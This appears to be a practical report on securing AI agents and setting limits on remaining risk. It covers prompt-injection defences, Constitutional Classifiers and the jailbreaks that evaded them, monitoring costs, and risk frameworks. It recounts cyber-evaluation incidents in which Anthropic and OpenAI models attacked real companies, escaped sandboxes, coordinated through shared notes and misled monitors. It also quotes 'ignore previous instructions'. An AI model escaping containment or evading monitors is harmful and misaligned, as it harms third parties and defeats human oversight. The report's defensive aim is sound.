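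The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in a research system called CyAgent. Yet it solved almost the same share of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent (45.9%). *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Hong et al., 2025) likewise found that existing benchmarks overestimate how well agents perform in real penetration tests. A buyer should therefore ask how the complete product has performed on real networks, and give little weight to puzzle scores or the model's name.

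### Tests that reached real companies

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems in the three incidents the company reported in July. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could search. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, had left the internet connection open.

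One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

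These incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its review and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. This was the earliest intrusion, dating from January, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. METR is now investigating separately and has permission to question employees about confidential matters.

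Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It later concluded that they had disregarded evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the internal model's test, the model usually continued its attack, so its decision to stop in the original test may have been luck. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because this time the environment really was simulated.

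Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular traced Meta's incident to the same fault as Anthropic's. Hiring one specialist firm gave competing developers access to its expertise but also exposed them to the same mistake.

Irregular argues that a full test of a model's hacking ability requires internet access (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). This is plausible, since real attackers use the internet. But Reuters reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected it to the internet. A test that requires internet access therefore needs strict control over which addresses the model can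 reach.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* summarises the new precautions. The models run in hardened environments without internet access, and their instructions list the systems they may attack. Testers check the environment for ways out before each run. During the run, monitoring software can block an action, end the test and alert a person. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck recommends that test networks refuse all outgoing connections by default and log every attempt.

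The check before each run would probably have prevented these incidents by revealing the open connection before a model could use it. Monitoring alone is less dependable. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the PyPI incident because they relied on Mythos 5's mistaken claims that the internet was simulated. Network restrictions can also fail, as when OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment and reach Hugging Face.

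The contract for a test that uses AI agents should specify who checks the isolation before each run. Anthropic and Irregular could both have made that check, and neither knew the connection was open.

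## Building and running safety infrastructure

Safety infrastructure has to work on every request, at any hour, whereas a penetration test lasts a week or two. The table shows how a request to the refund agent passes through nine components.

| Component | What it stops | Main cost | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and access tiers | Strangers opening a customer's record | Genuine customers who can't log in | One device signs in to dozens of accounts |
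| Input filter | Recognisable attacks and forbidden subjects | Compute, a short delay, blocked questions | Known attacks reach the model, or honest customers complain |
| The model's own training | Plainly worded misuse | Refusals of harmless requests | Answers change after the supplier's update |
| Tool permissions and isolation | Large losses after a successful attack | Tasks the agent can no longer do | The agent completes an action outside its limits |
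| Output filter | Leaked records and dangerous answers | Compute, answers that break off | Customers post screenshots of forbidden answers |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it makes attacks traceable | Storage and privacy risk | A refund has no matching log entry |
| Monitoring | Attacks that would otherwise continue unnoticed | False alarms | An outsider reports the attack first |
| Human review | Wrong decisions in unusual cases | Salaries and waiting time | Reviewers approve everything |
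| Shutdown and incident response | Further damage | Lost service and staff on call | Nobody can find the switch in a drill |

Developers have published measured costs for filters. There seem to be no comparable public figures for sign-in, logging or human review, so the prices below for these three are invented.

### Before the model answers

Sign-in lets the retailer offer access in tiers. Anyone can ask about the returns policy, a signed-in customer can see their own orders, and a customer who changed their e-mail address yesterday has to wait for a refund. Honest people bear most of the inconvenience. If 2,000 customers a day use the agent, 3% of them can't sign in and call the help line, and each call costs the retailer $5, the total is about $110,000 a year, which may well be more than it spends on all its filters.

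An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model. The simplest kind looks for suspicious phrases, but David C warns against this because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Labelling outside text as data makes prompt injection harder but doesn't prevent it.

Filters that use a language model can respond to the meaning of a request as well as its wording. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much such filters add to a model's own safety training. In a sample of attack prompts about weapons, about 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input filter reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without filters were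 probably low because the attackers had reworded many questions until they were nearly harmless. In another test, which used disguised questions about chemical weapons, 86% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training but no filters.

Safety training is a weak barrier against a determined user, even if it turns away people who ask plainly. The retailer can rerun a fixed set of test questions after each update to check whether the supplier has changed something important.

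### Limiting what the agent can do

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix the classic version of this flaw, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable. He therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk and wants designers to focus on ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do.

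Such rules can be cheaper than a more robust model because a programmer only has to anticipate the damage, not the wording of every request that could cause it. There are countless ways to ask for an undeserved $5,000 refund, but every refund has to go through the same payment software. A programmer can write a refund cap into that software once, and testers can check it in an afternoon. A filter, by contrast, uses compute on every message and needs new training examples whenever attackers find a new approach.

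Limiting a model's permissions works less well when the text it produces is itself harmful. If someone gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, a cap on payments doesn't help. Frontier developers therefore have to spend heavily on filters, while a shop can get most of its protection from permissions.

Limiting the agent's permissions also makes it less useful, though. Suppose it can refund up to $50, and 30 of the 200 customers who request refunds each day want more. If staff spend six minutes on each of those requests, they take three hours a day. Raising the cap to $100 might cut this to one hour, but a fraudster could then take twice as much each time.

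A more restrictive rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it reads. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Someone who received a kettle as a gift couldn't return it through the retailer's agent, because the order belongs to the giver. The agent also couldn't issue a refund while reading a courier's delivery note, even if the refund depends on that note, because the courier has no right to issue refunds. The retailer could recover some usefulness by having a separate model with no tools read the note and pass on only "delivered" or "not delivered". A hidden instruction in the note could still produce the wrong answer, but the loss would stay below the cap.

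National cyber agencies recommend even tighter limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in joint guidance released on 1 May by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). Taken literally, this advice rules out the refund agent, because customers' addresses and complaints are sensitive. The retailer could come closer to following it by showing the agent only the order number, the item and the price. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent. An ordinary web form, which contains no model to manipulate, could probably handle most returns.

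One of their scenarios closely resembles the retailer's system. An organisation uses an agent to sort support requests and look up accounts. It adds another company's scheduling tool, gives the tool broad access and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can use those old permissions to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the retailer's software should check permission for every action, and the refund agent should run separately from other agents. The checks take very little computing time, so most of the cost is the programmers' work.

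### A filter that became much cheaper

If an output filter checked only complete answers, a customer would wait ten seconds for a 500-word answer from a model that writes 50 words a second. Sharma and colleagues avoided this delay by scoring the answer as the model wrote it and stopping the answer once the score passed a threshold. The customer may still see the beginning of a forbidden answer before it is stopped. In their tests, a bug in the surrounding software also let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made one attack look like a complete success.

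Anthropic trained these filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and used a model to generate conversations about both. The list might permit school chemistry and forbid purifying restricted chemicals. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

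The 2025 paper describes two versions. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first, a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. No single report showed it answering all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The improved version reduced the success rate of chemical-weapons attacks from 86% to less than 5% in automated tests. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

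That increase in refusals was only 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that it was not statistically significant. A version of the classifiers that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The number of users wrongly blocked therefore depends heavily on which subjects a filter covers, and chemists will notice a chemistry filter far more than most people.

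*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of the system after attackers found ways around it. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through harmless text, and others had the model answer in code words, which looked innocent to a filter that read only the answer. The researchers first built an "exchange" filter that reads the question and answer together. They then put a filter that needs less compute in front of it, so that the exchange filter ran only on suspicious conversations. Finally, they replaced the first filter in this sequence with a linear probe, a formula that turns numbers the model has already calculated into a score for harmfulness.

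| Version | Compute compared with the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A simple formula explains most of the last saving:

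cost per conversation = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

If the second filter uses one unit of compute, the lighter filter used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5%, for a total of 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. For the conversations the probe passes on, the system combines its score with the second filter's. This works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

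Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute for the final system at roughly 1%. A developer that spent $1 billion a year running its models would pay about $10 million for such a filter, compared with $237 million at the 2025 rate. A probe requires access to the model's internal calculations, so the retailer benefits only if its supplier runs one. The retailer can still put a cheap filter in front of an expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about similar filters for Google's models, cites research that found large savings from this kind of arrangement.

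Some of the reported improvements look smaller in a fair comparison. The paper's summary gives a 40-fold saving relative to the exchange filter, the most expensive version, but the saving relative to the previous generation is about 29-fold. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures come from different measurements. On the same measure, refusals fell by slightly less than a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

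The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. In the final version, the testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. But experts outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks in the version with two filters after the programme's testers had found none.

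Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two methods of disguising questions and answers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage to the answers.

### Keeping useful logs

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool use. Failed actions are especially useful to log because attackers usually have to refine their method. For example, someone who fails to open 40 other customers' records may succeed on a later attempt.

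Storing the logs is cheap. If the retailer saves 20 kilobytes for each of 2,000 daily conversations, a year of logs takes up about 15 gigabytes. The bigger drawback is the risk of keeping another copy of customers' complaints and addresses, which the retailer has to protect and eventually delete.

Logs can also mislead investigators. The joint guidance warns that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the log shows that agent doing apparently legitimate work. The retailer should therefore record which customer and which piece of text led to each refund, and keep the logs where the agent can't change them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

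### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Monitoring usually means running software over the logs and sending anything suspicious to a person. A service might have a million conversations a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Conversations | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 1,000 |
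| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,010 |

Fewer than ten of the 1,010 alerts are real. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each takes 84 staff-hours a day. If each reviewer works 1,750 hours a year, the service would need about 18. At $80,000 each, they would cost about $1.4 million a year.

Even this monitor is far better than random checks. Reading a random 1% of conversations would take 833 hours a day and reveal one harmful conversation every ten days on average.

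Reducing false alerts would help much more than detecting more of the harmful conversations. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch four more harmful conversations every ten days, while lowering the false alert rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would save reviewers 75 hours of work every day. A second automated check could provide most of that saving. If it removed 98% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones, reviewers would have about 29 alerts a day, which would take less than two and a half hours to review. The service would then catch nine of the ten harmful conversations each day.

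Reviewers may stop paying attention when nearly every alert is false. Someone who closed all 1,010 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time, so managers can learn almost nothing about review quality from the share of correct decisions. They can learn more by secretly adding known harmful conversations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

With 2,000 conversations a day and the same rate of wrong flags, the retailer would get far fewer false alerts, about two a day. But a refund may leave the account before anyone reads the alert. Holding each refund for a few hours would give a reviewer time to cancel it, and most customers would hardly notice the delay.

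### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents were taking a hacking test without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products, because the researchers wanted to measure the agents' full ability.

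The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. OpenAI had provided this service because agents can do more if they can install software. The agents found flaws in it that let them send other requests through it, which gave them an indirect route to the internet. Many agents also shared the same credentials for the service, so they could leave notes there for each other, and a flaw that one agent found soon became available to the rest.

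OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand why the notes mattered. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

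Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest example of a failure to act, because the software detected suspicious activity and people let the test continue. OpenAI commissioned an independent review from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June comes mainly from the company's own investigation.

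The response was still slow after another alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 15:59, they took control of the underlying machine. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the tests on 19 July should have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. The rule will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If pausing experiments wastes $20,000 of computing time an hour, and staff pause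 them for two hours after each of ten false alarms a month, the false alarms cost $400,000 a month.

OpenAI's other changes were more disruptive. It rebuilt the compromised computer cluster, removed the package service from that research environment, and stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. Risky code must now run inside virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls. The company is also extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the response delayed the company's frontier training runs and that monitoring will take significantly more computing power. It gives no figures for either, but the delays may well have cost more than the new software.

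OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This safeguard would be very easy to add, although it might interfere with a test of the model's full ability.

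The test itself caused some of the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones agents discussed in their notes. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the test environment. Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop is an inexpensive precaution. The retailer could limit how many times its agent attempts a refund, then have the software pass the case to a person.

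## Setting the limit on remaining risk

After an organisation puts safeguards in place, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. A useful limit lets two people with the same evidence agree on whether the system has exceeded it. General risk standards call for such a limit but don't specify where to set it. Several older fields, including industrial safety and software reliability, have rules that produce a number.

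### What the general standards ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, leaves users to set their own risk tolerance. Where neither the law nor an industry's own rules set a limit, NIST advises organisations to define a reasonable one. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says they should then document the tolerance, estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, and demonstrate that the residual risk of the system they deploy does not exceed the tolerance. They should also record which risks they can't measure. A retailer could follow all of this advice whether it tolerated losses of $1,000 a year or $1 million.

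NIST is revising the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page gives no date for the new version, and no revised text seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. However, NIST has updated some related guidance. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft that NIST released in October, Witte (2026) recommends feeding the risk registers of individual systems into a profile of the whole enterprise's risks. A risk register lists each risk, its estimated size and what staff have done about it. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), this approach lets organisations describe technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks.

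The International Organization for Standardization publishes the other widely used standards. ISO 31000 covers risk management in general. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) summarises its prerequisites as a defined scope, an understanding of the organisation's circumstances, and documented criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this guidance to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by setting requirements that an auditor can certify an organisation has met. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, record how it treats each risk, and have designated managers approve the residual risks. A certificate therefore shows that managers chose a limit, but that limit may be lax.

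An organisation may not need a separate limit for AI. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, does not require them to define a separate risk appetite for AI. Its framework for examiners treats AI as something that can add to existing risks, such as credit and compliance. It also suggests classifying systems by their potential consequences instead of their sophistication, since a simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

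The retailer could do the same by counting the agent's false refunds towards its existing fraud limit for human staff. It would then have no reason to tolerate more fraud just because software paid the money. But if several of its services use one model, a faulty update could cause fraud, leaks and outages on the same day. The retailer should add up those losses, because no single category would show the total.

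### Risk matrices

Many organisations set their limit with a risk matrix. They give each risk a category for likelihood and another for impact, look up the combination in a grid, and refuse to accept any risk the grid marks as too high.

Even a two-by-two grid shows how this can go wrong. In this example, a likelihood of at least 50% a year counts as high, as does an impact of at least $500,000. A risk is low if neither its likelihood nor its impact is high, medium if one is, and high if both are. The retailer accepts low risks and must reduce all others. The four risks below are invented.

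| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Impact | Rating | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | $10,000 | Low | $500 |
| B | 45% | $450,000 | Low | $202,500 |
| C | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| D | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The retailer would accept risks A and B, although B's expected loss is about 400 times A's. It would spend money to reduce C and D, although B's expected loss is three times that of either.

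*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed both problems mathematically and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. If frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. Security risks often follow this pattern. For example, petty refund fraud happens every week, while the theft of a whole customer database almost never happens. A matrix with more categories distinguishes more risks, but two very different risks can still share a cell.

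Matrices also make it hard to add risks together. Twenty low risks, each with an expected loss of $10,000 a year, add up to $200,000, but the grid would not show the retailer that total.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Cox only advises using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind each rating. This more moderate position seems better for a small company, because quantitative estimates can also be guesses, and a matrix lets a few people sort a long list of risks in an afternoon. The company should give every category a numerical range, because two colleagues who agree that a risk is "medium" may have very different probabilities in mind. It should then estimate the loss directly for the largest risks.

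### Expected loss and very bad years

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for making such estimates. Jack Jones, a security executive, developed it, and the industry group The Open Group maintains it as a standard. An analyst estimates how often attackers try, what share of the attempts succeed, and how much each success costs, including later expenses such as handling complaints and paying lawyers.

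For the refund agent, an analyst might expect 20 attempts a year to plant hidden instructions in return forms. If 0.5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $5,000, the expected annual loss is

20 × 0.005 × $5,000 = $500

This is within the retailer's tolerance of $1,000. Breaking the estimate down also helps the retailer notice when the risk changes. If the retailer sees in its logs that attempts have risen to 60 a year, the expected loss is now $1,500, which is over the limit even if no attack has succeeded yet.

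Analysts are rarely sure of such numbers, so they often use ranges. Quinn and colleagues include three-point estimates among their techniques. For example, an analyst might estimate that investigating an incident would cost $1,000 at best, $4,000 most likely and $25,000 at worst. The analyst can then take the simple average of the three, which is $10,000. This is the mean of a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one and falls in a straight line to the highest. The average is two and a half times the most likely cost, so a budget based only on the most likely cost would usually be too small over many incidents.

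A Monte Carlo simulation combines several ranges by picking a value from each, calculating the loss for one simulated year, and repeating this perhaps 10,000 times. The results form a loss-exceedance curve, which shows the probability that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. The retailer can set limits at several points along the curve. The table below assumes a 10% chance of losing $5,000 to false refunds and, independently, a 1.5% chance of a data breach that costs $2 million.

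| Loss in one year | Highest probability the retailer accepts | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 20% | 11.4% |
| Over $100,000 | 2% | 1.5% |
| Over $1 million | 1% | 1.5% |

The agent fails only the last test. The two risks have a combined expected loss of $30,500 a year, which a company of this size could pay as an ordinary expense, but a single loss of $2 million might bankrupt it. Expected annual loss does not show this difference. The agent could pass if the retailer made a breach less likely or less expensive, for example by hiding customers' addresses from the agent.

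Simulating thousands of years can make an estimate look more reliable than it is, because the results rest entirely on the analyst's assumptions. If attackers succeeded 5% of the time instead of the assumed 0.5%, the expected loss from false refunds would be $5,000, and running the simulation longer would not reveal the mistake. The analyst should therefore tell managers which assumption would change the result most if it were wrong.

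### Fixed caps

A fixed cap rules out anything above a certain level of harm or probability, whatever the cost of staying below it. Caps on harm, such as the retailer's limit of $500 in refunds an hour, are often the easiest to enforce.

A cap on probability requires much more evidence. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe expect catastrophic failures of a large airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a claim because they know how often individual parts fail and can analyse how failures combine. This analysis is less reliable against an attacker, who looks for the combination that the engineers missed.

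Experience alone can't fill this gap for a new product. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 3,000 years of operation without a breach to show that the annual probability was below one in 1,000.

Caps can also be too lenient. If a company runs ten agents and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the company's total risk is almost 1%, so the cap should apply to their combined risk. Once a system's risk is below its cap, the organisation has no obligation to reduce it further, even if a $10 safeguard would halve it.

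### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law deals with that last problem by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually speak of making a risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, suggested these limits for a person's annual risk of death:

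| Annual risk of death | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE intended the figures as guidelines, not rigid rules. In the middle range, an organisation must adopt a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed.

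The gross disproportion test is designed to favour safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 a year and spares the retailer's customers an expected $4,000 of harm. The retailer would reject it if it only weighed costs against benefits. If it instead treated a cost as grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit, it would have to spend up to $12,000, so it would buy the safeguard.

A factor of two instead of three would have led to the opposite decision. HSE has not set one factor for all cases. In its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and from two to ten for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was.

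ALARP is useful to a deployer mainly because it requires the deployer to justify leaving out an available safeguard. The numerical limits are harder to adopt because they apply to deaths, and there is no agreed equivalent for leaked addresses or wrongly refused refunds. The retailer would have to set its own upper and lower limits before it could use the test.

### Comparison with a baseline

Another option is to require the agent to do no worse than the people it replaces. The retailer handles 200 refund requests a day, or 73,000 a year. If its staff decide 1% of them wrongly, they make 730 mistakes a year, and the retailer could set that as the agent's limit. Managers find this kind of limit easy to understand, and it accounts for the risks the old service already had.

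NIST warns that human baselines are difficult to apply systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. An employee's mistakes are usually scattered over the year, but a faulty update could make the agent decide all 200 of a day's refunds wrongly. The agent could also make refunds so easy to request that requests double, in which case an unchanged 1% error rate would mean 1,460 mistakes a year. The retailer should therefore limit the error rate, the total number of mistakes and the number in any one day.

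Frontier developers often make a similar comparison when they estimate marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for choosing different baselines, of which human performance is only one. The choice can determine the result, because a model might add a lot of risk compared with an internet search and almost none compared with a rival's latest product.

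Risk can also accumulate when the baseline moves. If a developer compared each new model with the previous one and allowed 10% more risk each time, the tenth new model could carry 2.6 times the original risk without any release breaking the rule. The developer can prevent this by keeping one fixed baseline and setting a limit on total risk.

### Error budgets

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a limit called an error budget. The team first decides how reliable a service has to be, and the error budget is the amount of failure that this target permits. While some of the budget is left, the team may keep releasing new features. Once it has used up the budget, it stops most releases and works on reliability.

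If the retailer wants 99.5% of the agent's 6,000 monthly refund decisions to be correct, the budget is 30 mistakes a month. If the agent makes 15 mistakes in the first three days, it will use up the budget in six days at that rate, so the team can start looking for the cause before then. The main benefit is that everyone has agreed in advance what will happen when the budget runs out, so programmers who want to release a feature can't argue for an exception that month.

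Error budgets work for mistakes that are frequent, similar in size and easy to correct, but they are a bad way to limit rare or serious harm. If the agent leaked the entire customer database, that could count as one mistake and leave 29 in the budget.

### From a board's appetite to a working limit

In the process Quinn and colleagues describe, managers turn a board's risk appetite into specific tolerances. The people who run each system then choose safeguards that meet those tolerances and report the results in a risk register.

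One example is a global retailer whose leaders want to minimise disruptions to customer-facing websites. The matching risk tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. Staff can measure both limits, but the tolerance doesn't limit how often outages may happen, so a four-hour outage every day would satisfy it.

In another example, the limit comes with a condition. A university accepts that students will lose up to 10% of their laptops, because preventing the losses would probably cost more than the laptops. It accepts this only if the rules prohibit storing sensitive information on them. The condition is meant to prevent a lost laptop from also exposing sensitive information, which would cost more. The refund agent's retailer could similarly tolerate some double payments as long as the agent has no access to card numbers.

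A complete tolerance statement needs a metric, a limit, a time window, an owner and an action to take if the system exceeds the limit. The retailer's board has said that it accepts small payment errors in return for faster service but does not gamble with customer data. Its managers might turn this into three limits:

| | Ordinary mistakes | Manipulated refunds | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
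| Metric | Refund decisions that a review finds to be wrong | Expected loss, from the number of attempts, their success rate and the refund cap | Confirmed cases in which a session opened another customer's record |
| Limit | 30 | $1,000 | Zero |
| Time window | Each calendar month | The next 12 months, with a new estimate every month | At all times |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Security lead | Security lead |
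| Action if exceeded | Stop releasing new features and fix the cause | Lower the refund cap the same day; switch off the refund tool if the estimate is still too high | Switch off record lookups at once; restart only with the chief executive's written approval |

If attempts rose to 60 a year and the expected loss to $1,500, the security lead could cut the largest possible loss from $5,000 to $2,500, which would halve the expected loss to $750. Quinn and colleagues use the term key risk indicator for a measure that an organisation can use to check whether its safeguards still control a risk. The number of attempts is a good indicator here because it can rise before anyone loses money.

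The limit on manipulated refunds applies to estimated losses, and actual losses in any single year will differ from the estimate. One successful attack would cost $5,000, five times the limit, but the estimate already assumed about one per decade. After one such loss, the security lead should check the estimate but need not assume that it was wrong. Two in the same year would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low, because the chance of that would be less than 0.5% if it were correct.

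The limit of zero for customer records means that one confirmed leak triggers the action, not that no leak is expected to happen.

When a risk stays above its limit after staff have tried every reasonable safeguard, Quinn and colleagues recommend that the people who run the system discuss it with the managers above them, who may adjust the limit or demand more security. If neither works, the remaining option is to avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the service. Under this arrangement, someone who wants to launch a product cannot raise its limit alone.

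### Catastrophes without loss data

A frontier developer can't estimate the risk of a mass-casualty attack the way a retailer estimates refund fraud, because there are no past cases to count. The lack of disasters so far proves little. If ten developers had each operated for three years without one, they would have a combined 30 years of experience. By the rule of three, this would only show that the annual probability for each developer was below about 10%.

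HSE suggested that the annual probability of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than one in 5,000. The developers would need about 15,000 years of combined operation to demonstrate this by experience alone.

An analyst can instead break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a group has to steal a model, use it to make a weapon and then carry out an attack. If each step has a probability between 1% and 10% once the previous one has happened, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000. A limit of one in 10,000 falls inside this range, so the analyst can't tell whether the risk is acceptable.

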